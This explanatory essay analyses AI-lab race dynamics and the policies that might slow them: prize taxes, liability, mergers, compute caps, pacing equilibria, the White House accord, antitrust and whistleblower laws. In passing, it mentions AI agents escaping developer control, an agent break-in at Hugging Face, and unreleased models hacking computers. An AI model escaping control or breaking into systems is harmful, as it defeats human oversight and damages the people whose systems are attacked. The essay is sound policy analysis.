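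Whether a promise to share the prize would slow a race depends on who gets the money. In the example of three competing firms, the size of the prize doesn't affect how fast they go, because a bigger prize makes both winning and staying safe more valuable. So firms that had promised to give half the prize to charity if they won would hurry just as much. If the winner instead split that half between the two losers, each loser would end up with half as much as the winner, and the risk of disaster would fall from 40% to 25%. Giving the money to the world's poor may be fairer than giving it to rival labs, but it would slow the race only if the firms valued the gift no matter which firm made it.

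A general tax on profits has the same weakness, since it takes an equal fraction whether a lab comes first or last. A tax on the prize alone would do more. In Gan's model, taxing away two thirds of the prize would lead labs to cut capability research from 50% of their computing power to about 8%, and the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 49%. Real tax authorities would struggle to distinguish profits earned by arriving first from those earned by making a better product. A heavy tax could also discourage useful work or drive companies abroad.

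No frontier lab appears to have adopted a windfall clause. OpenAI once had a similar arrangement, which limited its first investors' returns to 100 times what they put in and promised the rest to its non-profit. It dropped the limit when it restructured in October 2025.

Liability makes carelessness more expensive instead of making success less valuable. It is a weak deterrent when the harm exceeds everything the company owns, as in the earlier example of a $50 billion disaster. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) offers a partial answer. Before a release, a lab can't reliably tell whether a badly controlled system would cause an ordinary accident, which could bring a lawsuit, or a catastrophe that leaves nobody to sue. Both come from the same failure, so the precautions a lab takes to avoid a lawsuit also make a catastrophe less likely. But this works only if the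 same precautions prevent both. A filter that stops a chatbot from giving bad legal advice won't keep an AI agent from escaping its developer's control.

Compulsory insurance could help where companies can't pay for the harm they cause. American nuclear operators have to buy it and also contribute to a shared fund after a serious accident, although the law that requires this also limits their total liability. Insurers of AI labs would have to set a price for a disaster with no history of claims.

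In the United States, people can already sue AI companies under general laws on negligence and defective products, but courts have settled few of the hard questions. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) reports that a federal task force is considering how to use existing liability law against AI companies that do wrong. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law, is also investigating several AI companies.

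### Changing who competes

In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, when fewer firms hold the same total resources, some of those resources shift from speed to safety, so mergers could reduce the danger. Going from three firms to two also lowers the risk in the worked contest and in Gan's model, though by much more in Gan's.

The main drawback of mergers is that they concentrate power. One or two companies that controlled the most capable AI could overcharge customers and pressure governments, and they would have fewer rivals to expose their mistakes. They might also take less care over the ordinary faults customers notice. A merger wouldn't make the surviving company take harm to outsiders into account, so governments would still have to regulate it. American law currently bans mergers that may substantially reduce competition.

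Governments could instead limit computing power, which is easier to control than ideas because so few companies make the chips. But when few firms are competing, the limit could backfire by leaving them fewer resources for safety. Dziuda, one of the economists behind the merger result, told UChicago Harris (2026) that the best policy may be to limit the number of competitors and then support those that remain, so that they have the resources for both safety and progress.

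No major government appears to cap how much computing power domestic labs may use. The United States restricts exports of advanced chips to China. The European Union and California impose extra safety duties on some developers based on how much computation went into their models. Any fixed cap would restrict labs less over time, because better algorithms get more out of the same chips.

A government could also fund a careful developer of its own. According to UChicago Harris, a public project that put safety before speed could encourage private competitors to be more cautious. But it would be expensive, and like the companies founded for safety reasons, it might make rivals hurry if it came close to the frontier. Politicians might also start to care more about winning than about safety. Swiss public universities released an open language model, Apertus, in 2025, but it was much less capable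 than the leading commercial models, so it can't show how a public competitor at the frontier would affect private developers.

### One careful lab or a rule for all

A lab can slow down without waiting for a new law, but it may lose a lot by doing so. Gan calculated what would happen if one of three racing labs limited the share of its computing power it used for capability research, while the other two responded as they liked. With no limit, each lab uses 50% of its computing power this way, and the chance of catastrophe is 75%.

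| Limit on capability research | Chance of catastrophe if one lab adopts it | Chance of catastrophe if all three must |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 68% | 52% |
| 5% | 65% | 40% |
| 0.06% | 57% | 6% |

When only one of the three labs limits its research, the effect is 27–30% of what the same limit achieves as a common rule, a little less than the third we might expect. One lab's restraint therefore helps, but it does little to slow the others. Even when the careful lab almost stops, its rivals reduce their research only from 50% to 35%. By Gan's formulas, the careful lab's chance of winning the prize then falls from 33% to about 1%, compared with 19% under the 10% limit.

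UChicago Harris describes a more hopeful result, in which a firm that can convincingly commit to caution leads its competitors to slow down too. In Gan's model, rivals follow a small slowdown if the prize is large compared with what every lab gets whether or not it wins, but speed up if the prize is small. A tax on the prize could therefore slow the whole race but make rivals less likely to follow a lab that slows down.

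A rule could also require more safety work without limiting speed. If all three labs had to use 25% of their computing power for safety research instead of 5%, the chance of catastrophe in Gan's model would fall from 75% to 53.6%. Labs would respond by shifting computing power from customers to capability research, which would rise to 75% of the total. Adding a common limit on speed would reduce the chance of catastrophe to 4.1%. That limit alone would reduce it to about 6%, so in this model the pace matters much more than the amount of computing power used for safety.

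In theory, labs could also end the contest by publishing every capability finding immediately. No lab could get ahead, and each would have to consider the full danger of its own research because that research would advance every lab. Gan finds that labs would then choose the same slow pace that a common rule would impose. Actual open releases come late and leave some research private, so part of the contest would remain. Complete openness would also help foreign rivals and people who want to misuse the technology.

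### Can labs keep to a slower pace without a law?

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, study two firms that can speed up or slow down at any time. Safety research advances at a steady rate. A disaster can happen only while the more advanced firm's technology is ahead of safety research, and it would permanently end both firms' profits.

Suppose a firm's profits grow by 20% a year when it develops at full speed, a rival doing the same cuts that growth by 10 percentage points, and safety research moves at half of full speed. Profits then grow by 10% a year if both firms race, and by 5% with no danger if both pace themselves to safety research. Pacing is therefore better for both if racing carries a risk of disaster above 5% a year. If the risk is above 10%, a firm gains by slowing down for a while even when its rival always races. Between 5% and 10%, both racing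 and pacing are equilibria, so the outcome depends on what each firm expects the other to do.

Faster safety research makes pacing easier to sustain, because firms give up less growth by waiting for it. If safety research moved at 80% of full speed, the two thresholds would fall to 2% and 4%.

Secrecy makes pacing harder, because a firm that speeds up unnoticed can build a lead before its rival reacts. If firms discount future profits by 12% a year, the formulas give these limits for the original example:

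| Yearly risk of disaster while racing | Longest delay in noticing a rival's progress at which pacing can last |
|---|---|
| Below 5% | Pacing can't last |
| 5.5% | 1.5 years |
| 6% | 3 years |
| 7% | 6.5 years |
| 10% or more | Any delay |

Some of these delays are long enough to make secrecy look like a minor problem. But the model assumes that both firms know how dangerous racing is. A chief executive who puts the risk at 2% a year has no reason to keep to a pact that makes sense at a risk of 7%. Similarly, a RAND model suggests that incentives will favour hurrying until coordination is based on a shared understanding of the dangers. Even with that understanding, both firms might race, because racing remains a possible equilibrium in the two-firm model at every delay.

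### What company leaders have proposed

Hassabis and Amodei both said at Davos in January 2026 that they would favour a pause if everyone joined it, and in July employees of several labs asked for tools to slow frontier AI development. Amodei (2026) went further in September in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, arguing that the industry had to slow down so that work on preventing disasters could keep up. He worried that AI had begun to help build its own successors, and that agents like those behind the July break-in at Hugging Face would become much more dangerous. He thought that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if researchers used it to make AI follow human intentions.

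The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* describes Amodei's plan. Each lab would first give a team of outside evaluators permanent access similar to an employee's. Labs in democratic countries would also agree on safety standards and limits on unchecked progress. Their governments would then try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Amodei did not ask labs to stop training models.

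Altman agreed that the industry should pace frontier AI development and promised that OpenAI would also admit outside evaluators. Musk wrote, "Dario is right." According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, Musk later added that research was unlikely to slow, but that companies could keep new capabilities from the public. This greatly qualifies his agreement, because a model that is never released can still speed up research or break into someone else's computers.

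Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that neither man endorsed the whole plan. It adds that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares and that xAI had raised $20 billion to speed up its AI development. Labs have made firm promises about evaluators, where a promise requires relatively little of them, but not about speed.

Bueno de Mesquita told UChicago Harris that companies may ask for rules because common limits relieve the pressure to sacrifice safety in order to keep up. Some people suspect instead that companies want to keep out competitors. If Bueno de Mesquita is right, a rule that companies support out of self-interest could also be good for everyone else.

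### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the Trump administration's new name for AI). According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), the one-page text commits each company to monitor its models for dangers such as hacking and to have an internal team make sure the monitoring works. An outside auditor must check both, and an independent board committee must review the results.

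The accord is voluntary and sets no penalties. It doesn't limit how fast labs develop AI or require them to publish the audits. Gan concludes that the accord would not slow the race in the model, although it could lower the risk by leading labs to do more or better safety research. Turning the accord into law would make the audits compulsory but still let each lab choose its speed.

The companies have since agreed to some deadlines. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that on 3 December they promised to form the internal teams and hire the auditors by the end of the year, and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. They also said they would aim for their board committees to meet by the same January date. A company that meets these dates will have the right people in place, but those people may not have the power to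 delay a launch. Companies will also hire their own auditors, which raises the same problem as with credit rating agencies.

*White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reported that the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them. But the government has shown that it can stop a release. Fortune (2026) reported that in June the government effectively took two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, off the market by subjecting them to export controls, then worked with the company to strengthen their security before they became available.

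That intervention shows that the government doesn't always need a new AI law to delay a model, but officials made the decision case by case. NDTV's *Trump Signs Order Giving Government Access To AI Models Before Release* describes a more regular arrangement, under which developers may give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before release. In August the White House declined to publish its framework for reviewing models, so outsiders can't check whether it is strict or treats competitors equally.

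### Competition law and foreign rivals

Labs that agreed to slow down together might break American antitrust law, which usually forbids competitors to agree to limit what they produce. An agreement to release fewer or weaker models could look similar. Regulators have good reason to be suspicious of such agreements. In 1969 the US government accused the country's largest car makers of conspiring to delay pollution-control equipment, and the companies settled without admitting that they had.

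Agreements on safety standards are less risky. Gan cites Justice Department guidance that qualifying research ventures and standard-setting are judged by their overall effects. Even so, Amodei wrote that some useful kinds of coordination "are legally challenging, and will require government support". Labs also can't assume that the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, would approve a pact. Baker Botts reports that he has warned companies against using safety concerns to obtain rules that protect them from competition. Congress could grant an antitrust exemption. A government limit on every lab would avoid much of the problem, because the labs wouldn't have to agree among themselves.

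A national limit wouldn't bind foreign labs. Amodei wants to keep advanced chips and chip-making equipment from China and to protect American models from theft and unauthorised copying, so that China doesn't overtake the United States during a slowdown. These measures could let American labs slow down, but they might also make China less willing to do the same. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that racing makes it much harder for the two countries to cooperate on essential safety research and encourages secrecy.

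An international limit would also need inspections. Large training runs are hard to hide completely because they use thousands of chips and a great deal of electricity for months. But an inspector who counts chips can't easily tell whether they are being used to train a new model or to answer customers' questions. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* finds that verification slows a race while the technology is developing but makes it less stable near the end, when one side may try to break away and win. A treaty would therefore be most likely to break down near the end of the race, when a violation would be most dangerous.

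### Audits, whistleblowers and public computing power

Embedded evaluators could help competitors trust each other. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that an organisation such as METR could track a lab's unreleased models, so that rivals would learn about a sudden acceleration sooner. An evaluator could report only whether a lab was keeping to the agreed pace, because revealing how close a rival is could make labs hurry. Evaluators also need the right to publish unwelcome findings, and funding that the lab can't cut off.

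Employees can reveal what evaluators miss. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and report serious incidents to the state. It also forbids retaliation against employees who report a catastrophic danger, if their job is to assess or manage such risks, and requires large developers to give them an anonymous way to report it inside the company. These protections might not have covered Coxon, who trained models.

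The maximum fine under the California law is $1 million per violation. A lab with annual revenue of $40 billion takes in that much in about 13 minutes, so the fine alone is unlikely to deter it. Publicity or customer lawsuits may matter more.

New York has passed a similar law, the RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. Illinois has a whistleblower law that isn't specific to AI. Since 2025 it has protected workers who tell a public body, in good faith, about a substantial and specific danger to public safety. These laws may not all survive, because in December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

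Even an employee who is protected from retaliation could lose money if a scandal lowered the value of their shares. The US securities regulator pays people who report securities fraud 10–30% of the penalties it collects, if these exceed $1 million. At the same rates, a $1 million fine would give an AI whistleblower at most $300,000, far less than the $3 million of unvested shares in the earlier example. Larger fines would allow larger rewards, but those rewards might also encourage weak or exaggerated complaints.

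Public computing power could make university work more attractive to researchers who leave mainly because they lack chips. The United States has run a pilot of a shared national resource since 2024, and California's law set up a group to plan a public computing cluster. In 2023 planners estimated that the full national version would cost $2.6 billion over six years. Based on their October forecasts, the four big technology companies were spending that much about every 31 hours in 2026.

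Universities can't match the frontier labs, but they don't need to train the largest models to repeat experiments or test models that others have released. Giving universities more computing power is more likely to improve independent research than to slow the race, because it wouldn't close the pay gap with the labs, and some of the students who learned to use it would later join them.

### The case against slowing down

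Slowing AI development would also delay its benefits. Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and he has said that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI would prevent a tenth of those deaths, delaying it by a year would lead to about 6 million more deaths.

A delay in AI that reduced the chance of human extinction by about 0.07 percentage points would save, on average, as many people now alive as would die because AI's medical benefits came later. If the worst realistic disaster would kill 10 million people, however, the delay would have to reduce its chance by 60 percentage points to save as many. People can therefore agree about AI's medical benefits and still disagree about slowing down, because they expect disasters of very different sizes. The calculation also assumes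 that a slower pace would delay medical uses as much as dangerous ones, but a narrower rule might delay medical uses less.

Rules can also protect companies that are already ahead. A large lab can spread the cost of lawyers and auditors over billions of dollars of sales, while a new one can't. Fudenberg and Koh cite the writer Cory Doctorow and the investor Ben Horowitz among critics who fear that government intervention would mainly protect incumbents. The concern could still be valid even though Horowitz's firm invests in AI start-ups.

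Exempting smaller developers helps, and California applies its strictest requirements only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. A limit on speed could also cover only the most advanced labs. In the slower race that Fudenberg and Koh describe, the leader waits while the follower catches up, so slowing down reduces the leader's advantage. That would help competition, but it gives the leader a reason to resist a slowdown.

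The most serious objection is that careful labs would slow down while careless ones would not. Suppose a careful lab and a careless lab are equally likely to build a very powerful system first. The careful lab's system would have a 10% chance of causing a disaster and the careless lab's a 30% chance, so the overall risk is 20%. If the careful lab slows down enough to halve its system's risk to 5%, but its chance of finishing first falls to 20%, the overall risk rises to 25%.

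In Gan's model, one lab's restraint makes the world safer because the labs are equally dangerous and each one's research adds to the danger whether it wins or not. In the invented example, restraint makes the world less safe because only the winner can cause a disaster and the rival is careless. If a common rule halved both labs' risks without changing their chances of winning, the overall risk in the example would fall to 10%. The rule would have to bind the careless lab, which would be hardest if that lab were abroad.
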